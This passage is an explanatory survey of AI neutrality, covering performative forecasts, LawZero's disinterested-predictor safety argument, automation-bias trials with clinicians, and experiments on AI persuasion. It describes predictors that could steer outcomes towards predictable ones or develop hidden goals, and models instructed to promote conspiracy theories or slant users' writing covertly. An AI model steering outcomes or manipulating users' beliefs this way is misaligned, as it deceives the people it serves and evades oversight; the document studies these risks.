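It is less clear what this means for neutrality. A developer who makes the scores as accurate as possible will tend to get calibration and lose balance, and could say that she was pursuing accuracy and never chose between ideals of fairness. That defence is reasonable if she does not know about the theorem, but if she knows about it and keeps calibration anyway, she has accepted a particular distribution of errors. Human judges are in the same position, because the theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including people's own estimates.

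Chouldechova notes, in the defender's favour, that fairness is a social and ethical idea, and that whether unequal errors hurt anyone depends on how people use the score. US federal courts, for example, have a score called PCRA that is meant to guide efforts to reduce the risk that convicted people reoffend. A false alarm there may give someone help he did not need, rather than extra months in prison. The theorems also do not apply where the groups do not differ, or to a program that predicts rainfall, which involves no groups of people. So they do not show that every predictive system favours some outcome.

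### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts affect many outcomes, though what a doctor's screen shows does not affect whether a patient has an infection. A *performative prediction* is a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts, because people act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation program after a concert. If it sends enough drivers down the fastest road, that road fills up and is no longer the fastest.

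Some predictions of this sort cause the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns a hospital patient a high chance of dying. The doctors then withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Other predictions prevent the outcome they predict. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to return to hospital soon after going home, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient well. Someone who later checked the records would count the first prediction as correct and the second as wrong, although the second was far more useful.

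A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted. Sometimes no such forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. If distancing always keeps cases low and doing nothing always leads to many, then a high forecast results in few cases and a low forecast results in many, so every forecast is wrong.

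Economists proved in 1954 that at least one self-consistent forecast always exists if people react smoothly to forecasts, with no sudden jump at one half. A graph of the resulting probability against the announced probability shows why. The graph is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the two probabilities are equal.

The curve may meet the diagonal more than once. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) addresses this case. A founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Heitzig supposes that if the system announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 also comes true, but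 it is unstable, because a slightly different number would set off a drift towards 0.1 or 0.9. All three answers are correct, so asking for a correct answer does not settle which one the founder should get, and the one she gets will largely determine what happens to her company.

### When accuracy favours an outcome

A simpler variant shows how a system might come to choose. Suppose that only 0.1 and 0.7 are self-consistent, and that the developers train the system by waiting to see what happens and then penalising it by the squared error, a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy. If the system announces p and the startup succeeds, the error is (1 − p)². If the startup fails, the error is p². Since the announcement comes true, success has probability p, and the expected error is:

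p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For 0.1 this gives 0.09, and for 0.7 it gives 0.21. Training that repeatedly adjusts the system to reduce its error would therefore favour 0.1, and the startup would have a 10% chance of success instead of 70%. Nobody gave the system the goal of making companies fail. Training favours failure here only because near-certain failure is easier to predict than likely success. With Heitzig's original numbers, 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09 while 0.8 does worse at 0.16, so training favours predictable outcomes, whether good or bad.

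Such a penalty may not even produce a correct forecast. Suppose that announcing p makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25. If the system announces 0, the true probability is 0.1, so the forecast is wrong, but the expected error is only 0.10. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that when forecasts affect outcomes, the standard scoring rules cannot be relied on to give a correct forecast the best score.

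Researchers call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use. They call it *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower error when each is judged on the data it produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that the optimum is usually the more desirable target because its error is lower. In the last example, though, 0.5 is the stable forecast and 0 is an optimal one. A developer who aims for the optimum lets the model reduce its error by changing the world as well as by describing it.

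This pull exists only if the forecast can affect the event and the developers reward results that they observe afterwards. Training on an archive of old cases, none of which the model influenced, does not reward it for steering events. The example shows how a preference could arise from a seemingly harmless measure of success, but it does not show that every forecasting system has one.

Boeken and colleagues suggest conditional forecasts as a partial remedy. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster could announce that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, which is correct whatever the officials decide. This works only if the conditions cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. Another difficulty is that events test the forecast only for the option people choose. A forecaster could give a falsely gloomy account of one option to push people towards the other,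 where the result is easier to predict, and the false part would never be tested. One solution Boeken and colleagues examine is to reward the forecaster partly according to how well things turn out for the person taking the advice. That may make the advice more useful, but the forecaster would no longer be neutral, because it would have a stake in someone's preferences.

### LawZero's disinterested predictor

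LawZero's researchers want accurate forecasts from an AI that has no stake in the outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety argument for the part of the Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. The paper describes a design rather than a finished system. For example, it gives requirements for the step that prepares the training data, but no complete algorithm.

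That step is meant to stop the predictor from picking up human aims. People write to persuade, flatter or deceive, and a model that learns to continue their text learns to do the same. LawZero would therefore attach a source to each claim. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true, even though the Sun does not revolve around the Earth. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as plain facts. The predictor would have to infer from all the evidence whether Ptolemy was right, and many web pages claiming the Earth is flat would mainly be evidence about the people who wrote them.

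Training must also not depend on the consequences of the predictor's answers. The developers fix the data before training begins, and they may not reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, according to what happened after it gave a forecast. In the variant with 0.1 and 0.7, the predictor would not be rewarded for picking the more predictable future. The rule also excludes training on users' approval. Developers may add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

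A small example in the paper shows what this neutrality excludes. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. To steer the counter to position 5, the predictor would announce high probabilities when the counter was left of 5 and low ones when it was right of 5. Bengio and colleagues want training to treat mirror-image futures alike, and a predictor with that symmetry could not steer towards 5 without pulling equally towards −5. But it could still hold the counter near zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out a great many preferences but not a preference for things staying where they are, a gap the researchers mention themselves.

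Finally, the researchers would ask the predictor counterfactual questions. In the version Fornasiere and colleagues describe, the researchers ask how likely an event would be if the predictor were to output a certain number, then repeat the question with other numbers. "How likely is success if you announce 0.1?" has one correct answer, and so does the same question about 0.7, so the predictor can't select among several correct answers. Checking the answers is harder because people see only what follows from the number actually announced, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

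Someone still has to decide which number the founder gets. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to separate software that follows written rules people can audit. One rule they would allow is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. To apply it here, someone would have to say whether a failed startup counts as harm. That is a value judgement, but it would be written down where other people could object to it.

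### The safety argument and its limits

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They imagine sorting all possible predictors into bands by training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. At any step, the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

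The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. The researchers expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind, such as a system escaping human oversight, would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 healthy users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The researchers expect C to be small because training without a signal from consequences does not directly select for the dangerous predictors.

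The case for a small C seems stronger. Bengio and colleagues offer the chatbot calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the calculation shows how much independence matters. Errors often have a common cause. For example, a predictor that underestimated the danger of gradual flattery might misjudge all 10,000 replies. The researchers accept that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if the relevant errors hardly affect the training error. They also say that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice, although a search that found many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small.

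The argument also requires the data and the predictor's starting assumptions to be neutral, so nobody may have selected the data to steer its later forecasts. The software around the predictor includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too much. The researchers assume that this guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor were perfectly honest, but they note that many individually acceptable releases could add up to something worse. People must also specify the harm in advance, and the researchers leave open how to do so, which they call a very difficult normative question.

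LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument addresses only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Even if every assumption holds, it shows only that this danger is small, and someone could still use accurate answers to do great harm.

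### Removing the choice instead of the influence

Heitzig objects to the simplest kind of counterfactual question, which asks how likely an event is if nobody ever learns the answer. A founder who asks this is about to read the answer, so the answer describes a situation she is not in. In Heitzig's version of the startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 without a forecast. If the system announces 0.4, people lose some confidence and the chance falls to about 0.31. If it announces 0.31 instead, the chance falls to about 0.23. Asking how likely the event is for each possible output accounts for this effect, but it again leaves several self-consistent answers to choose from.

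Heitzig does not think the influence itself needs fixing, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. Heitzig worries that a capable system could choose between correct answers to bring about outcomes it happened to favour. The proposal would remove only that choice, by having the system report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance, instead of one number.

The rule assumes that people who hear a set of probabilities may settle on any part of it. The set should contain exactly the probabilities that could result when they do. Several sets may pass this test, and the system must report the smallest, which exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. To find it, one starts with 0.4, the chance of success without a forecast, and adds 0.31, the chance that results from announcing 0.4. One then adds the results of announcing 0.31 alone and of announcing both numbers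 together, and continues until nothing new appears or the changes are too small to matter.

In the startup example, this set runs from 0.1 to 0.4 with some gaps. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because nobody who starts from 0.4 would arrive at them. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that includes every self-consistent number, which gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. The system has no discretion under either rule, but someone has to choose the rule, and Heitzig calls that choice "a real modelling decision".

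That decision can matter a great deal to the founder. Under Heitzig's formula for how people react to a range, the startup's chance of success is about 41% if the reported range is 0.1 to 0.9, and about 22% if it is 0.1 to 0.4. Neither rule depends on whether companies succeed, yet one gives this company nearly twice the chance that the other does. A system built by Heitzig's method would be neutral in the sense of preferring no outcome, but it would change the founder's decisions, and its designers would still be responsible for the rule.

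### The systems nearest to neutral

These difficulties shrink when the answer cannot affect the fact in question. Heitzig proves that the set then contains a single number, the ordinary probability. Forecasts of eclipses and of rain at a particular weather station are examples. Announcing the forecast doesn't change the event, so only one forecast is correct and no one can steer the outcome by choosing among correct forecasts. Someone still has to decide how much water in the gauge counts as rain, but few people have reason to care exactly where that line is.

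A proof checker comes even closer to neutrality. It tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, and it reports whether the proof is valid. Because the probability of validity is 0 or 1, every threshold in between gives the same result, so it makes no difference how serious each kind of error would be. Perfect prediction is also one of the two cases in which all the conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues can hold together. And reading the result cannot change whether the steps follow. If "neutral" means preferring no outcome, a proof checker seems to be a counterexample to the claim that no AI system without goals is ever neutral.

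People still choose which statements to prove and how to express them. Suppose a company defines fairness as giving the same result whatever a defendant's race, and proves that its bail score meets this definition. The proof may be valid even if the score relies on postcodes that largely reveal race, because the definition doesn't rule this out. The checker confirms only that the proof matches the definition, but a judge who sees the score labelled "verified" may think it confirms more.

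People also decide what to do with a valid proof. A proof that a widely used encryption method has a weakness could help its owners repair it or could equally help a thief read other people's messages, and the checker would return the same result for both.

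## Experiments on whether people catch bad AI advice

People who call advisory AI a neutral tool usually assume that whoever reads its output will catch its mistakes. On this view, a doctor should notice when a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit the patient, whatever thresholds and targets the system's makers chose. Researchers can test this assumption by planting errors in the advice and counting how many people act on them.

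### How the experiments work

In the standard design, researchers prepare cases with known answers, such as X-rays or written descriptions of patients, and randomly assign participants to see correct or faulty advice, which they are free to ignore. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers is probably due to the advice and not to differences in skill.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Njeri would have made a commission error if AI Consult had recommended the wrong drug and she had prescribed it against the evidence in her own notes. She would have made an omission error if it had shown a green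 tick for the boy with the heart defect and she had skipped an examination she would otherwise have done. Omission errors are harder to study because researchers have to know what the clinician would have done without the program. Most of the experiments below plant wrong suggestions, so they reveal more about commission errors.

The measured harm from faulty advice also depends on the comparison group. Suppose doctors get 75% of cases right unaided, 85% with correct advice and 70% with faulty advice. Faulty advice then looks 15 points worse than correct advice, but it is only 5 points worse than no advice.

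### Two trials with physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

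Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

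These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so scores probably fell further among those who read the faulty advice. Scores fell even though the physicians had taken the course and were free to ignore the advice.

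The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show how many of the physicians would have got the same cases wrong on their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that included such a group, though participants answered questions rather than diagnosing patients. When nothing depended on the answers, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, and they were more confident. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, as well as prompting answers from people who would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know.

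A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether cues about ChatGPT's accuracy could reduce physicians' over-reliance on it. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of them. Both groups saw the same errors, but only one group saw the two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic-light colour and averaged from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (1.4 to 13.9).

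That is a little over half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, but the comparison is rough. The second trial used a newer model and gave nobody error-free advice, so it didn't directly measure what a full recovery would have been. The confidence interval is also wide, ranging from a tenth of the original loss to nearly all of it.

It is also unclear why the cues helped, since the researchers tested both together. A red light may have made physicians look at the case again, as the researchers hoped. But the light was also a second opinion from three other models, and a physician could have deferred to it as readily as to ChatGPT. Patients would benefit either way, but physicians would have become better at checking only in the first case.

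### Moving part of the way towards the advice

Advice can mislead even people who do not fully adopt it. One way is through anchoring, in which a piece of information pulls someone's estimate towards it even if they have good reasons to disregard it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) studied anchoring in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system. The predictions were highly accurate for about half of the images and had substantial errors for the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

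Researchers often measure anchoring by the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 20%, the AI predicts 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model, in which the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate 0.55. Without the countdown the weights were 0.41 and 0.57, and with it they were 0.48 and 0.50. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

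Their estimates improved on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists often need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and one common method requires 25%. If they overestimate a sample that falls short, the test may miss a mutation. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 67 crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The experts corrected a mistake in 29 of these, but replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38.

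Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful reversals as an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The countdown made such reversals worse but not more frequent. The estimates were wrong by 27.8 points on average with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among experts who were right and received wrong advice must be higher. But people who judge images by eye sometimes change their minds after two weeks anyway. Nobody in the study repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without it.

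Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the damage, as it did for the pathologists, but the share for very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

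### When people reject good advice

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often failed to follow sound advice, and other studies have found the same. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so it had useful information that physicians mostly failed to use.

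How much people rely on AI seems to depend on the person and the task. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct than on incorrect advice but mostly trusted their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians sometimes accepted wrong recommendations or dismissed alerts, and that their trust could collapse after they saw the AI make a mistake.

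Whether people should follow the advice more or less often therefore depends partly on who is more accurate. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor may overrule it. Assume for simplicity that overruling a wrong diagnosis always produces the right one and overruling a right diagnosis always produces a wrong one. If the doctor catches five of the ten errors but also overrules nine of the 90 correct diagnoses, the pair gets 86 patients right, four fewer than the AI alone. A doctor who catches five errors improves on the AI alone only by overruling fewer than five correct diagnoses.

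Meta-analyses suggest that such losses are common. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than roughly 74% of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that this average includes a gain of 0.46 from adding the AI where people alone were better, and a loss of 0.54 from adding the person where the AI alone was better.

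In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Few experiments tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on only 171 results. The experiments also varied a great deal. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may be due to other features of those experiments.

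A combination of human and AI can fall short because people accept bad advice or because they reject good advice, and these averages do not separate the two. They do show that people often don't tell good advice from bad well enough to improve on the AI. This weakens the case for human review as a safeguard, but users still do better on average with the advice than without it.

### Feedback, explanations and deciding first

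People misjudge advice partly because they often never learn whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered difficult two-choice questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, an unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and a helpful one 38% of the time.

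Answers in medicine are rarely so prompt and clear, and even seeing outcomes may not be enough for people to catch bad advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which participants, including physicians, saw AI classifications and what happened to patients with and without a treatment. The physicians still struggled to learn from results that contradicted the AI. Rewards for accuracy may help more. In the experiment on saying "I don't know", people who earned rewards for correct answers asked for AI advice less, overruled it more and were more often right.

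Explanations have had mixed results in helping clinicians catch bad AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. But *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists in another study made the best diagnoses, and relied on the advice more appropriately, when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A plausible reason is that this format gives radiologists specific claims to check.

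Another suggestion is that people should decide before they see the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) point out that physicians usually ask colleagues for advice after looking at a case themselves, whereas software may show its answer first and lead them to look for evidence that confirms it. They suggest that giving AI advice only on request might help. The advice was optional in both of the trials by Qazi and colleagues, though, and it still did harm in the first. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues recorded an answer before the conversation, and many gave up correct answers anyway. Deciding first may well help, but none of these studies compared people who did so with people who saw the advice first.

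### Comparing AI advice with a faulty thermometer

A defender of neutrality could compare every planted error described so far to a fault in a thermometer. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees when a child's temperature is 39.5, a doctor may send the child home, but the mistake doesn't show that the thermometer has values. People benefit from relying on sources that are usually right, but the same reliance hurts them when a source is wrong.

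This defence would be weaker if people were less alert to an error from AI than to the same error from another source. The two trials by Qazi and colleagues and the pathology and mammogram studies don't test this, because the faulty advice in all of them came from AI or appeared to.

Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice often led to wrong diagnoses. About 28% of the radiologists, and 42% of the physicians from internal and emergency medicine, gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received it. The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy, although the radiologists rated the advice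 as worse when they thought it came from AI. Each physician saw only two pieces of inaccurate advice, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

If anything, people may be more careful with advice they think comes from AI. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. In the first experiment, participants agreed with 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the incorrect advice. They agreed about as often with advice they thought came from AI as with advice they thought came from other participants, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the supposed AI advice. The researchers' model of the decision process suggests that people wanted more evidence before responding to AI. The delay persisted in a second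 experiment, where the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists.

Rating studies also give little evidence that people trust advice more because it comes from AI. Participants in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) rated the same AI-written advice more highly when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted online comments containing faulty arguments more when the comments were labelled as written by a human.

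One experiment by Jones and colleagues seems to show the opposite, since participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers were other participants, who wrote their own arguments. The models' arguments may have been better, so the experiment did not compare equal errors from different sources.

The evidence so far favors the defender of neutrality, since people do not seem to excuse an error because a machine made it. The form of the advice is a bigger problem for neutrality, because it can change how people respond to the same answer. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues compared a conversation with a language model to a single line stating the model's answer. The conversation was much more persuasive. It also gave participants something to evaluate, but this helped only those who were already very confident in their own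 answers. Only with them were the models more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones. With the single line, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones.

Presentation can also make advice more useful. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when advice labelled as coming from AI was accompanied by marks on the X-ray. All the advice was correct, so the study cannot show whether the marks would help physicians notice a mistake or make it more convincing.

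These findings support Tollon's point that design affects how strongly an artifact invites an action. Developers who choose between a bare answer, a chain of reasoning and a friendly conversation partly determine how often users will accept a wrong answer. That is a reason to think the user's judgement depends on the design, although it doesn't show that the system favours a particular diagnosis. The effect isn't unique to AI, since a persuasive colleague can also talk a doctor out of a correct diagnosis, but it does distinguish these systems from simpler tools such as thermometers, which give a reading without any argument for it.

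A thermometer also does only one job, so a doctor who has found it reliable for fevers has no occasion to trust it about drug doses. Many people use the same chatbot for many jobs, and their trust in it for one may affect their trust in it for another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a different level of accuracy for each task. Participants who thought the system 10 points more accurate at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. They then adjusted their expectations at about half the rate that would be correct under probability theory. Some carry-over is reasonable if skill at one task is a sign of skill at another. People may also judge a versatile colleague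 this way, but the experiment did not test that.

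## Experiments on whether AI advice changes beliefs, values and conduct

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system has been misled about how to treat her patient, but she still wants the patient to recover. People also ask chatbots about politics, or whether they owe a friend an apology, and the answers could change what they want or think is right. Calling the system a neutral tool leaves out this possibility, because it suggests that users bring their own ends and the tool only helps them reach those ends.

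An AI system can change someone's mind and still be neutral. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that the charity he supports spends most of its income on fundraising, and he starts giving to another one. If the figures are correct and fairly chosen, the chatbot has informed him. It has steered him if the change depends on his not knowing something, such as that the figures are false or that the other charity paid for the answer. One way to tell the difference is to disclose what people didn't know, or correct the false claims, and see whether the change lasts.

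### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and had similar effects.

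Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which the AI rebutted the false claims from the first. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The increase disappeared after the correction, so it looks like steering. But the drop below the starting level suggests that the second conversation did more than cancel the false claims. A persuasive model was also arguing against the theory, which might have lowered participants' belief whatever they had heard before.

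Another experiment avoids this problem because the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate claims. When it argued against a theory, belief still fell by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 without the instruction. When it argued for a theory, belief rose by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9. The debunking therefore seems to have worked mostly by informing people, while most of the increase in belief depended on falsehoods.

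The remaining 4.6 points suggest that a truthful adviser need not be neutral. Only about 6% of the model's claims in those conversations were clearly false, although about nine in ten of the theories were. The model could apparently mislead people mainly through selective use of true claims. Participants were also poor at noticing a slant. In the first two experiments, they rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it took, and said they learned more from it when it promoted the conspiracy.

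A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Safeguards like these favour some beliefs over others, so they make the system value-laden, though in a way most people would probably want.

### Political persuasion

Much larger experiments on politics show the same pattern of persuasion through apparent facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK. They instructed 19 language models to persuade people on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people's opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side on a 100-point scale than those of people who had no such conversation.

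The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Giving plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims, so this persuasion differed from simply informing people. For example, 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

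The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People apparently responded to the number of factual claims they heard, whether or not the claims were true. If so, they would have moved towards both well-supported and badly supported positions.

Somebody told the models in these experiments to persuade, so a defender of neutrality can fairly say that the ends were that person's, as they would be with a leaflet. Talking with a model did, however, move people 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written. The defence is also less convincing when the influence comes from a developer's routine changes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o under the same instructions. The later version was 3.5 points more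 persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

### Assistants that finish people's sentences

A writing assistant can favour one side less obviously than a chatbot that argues with its user. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favour one side.

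Participants were free to ignore the suggestions, and wrote 63% of their sentences without them. But people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The average shifts in attitude were modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

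Few participants noticed the slant. 10% called the suggestions unbalanced when these matched their likely opinion, and 30% when they didn't. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect, because posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of moving gradually towards it. They suggest that people may also infer what they think from what they have just written.

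Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, later worked on a follow-up about subjects such as the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of the suggestions also moved. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, people's attitudes shifted even when the team told them, before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased.

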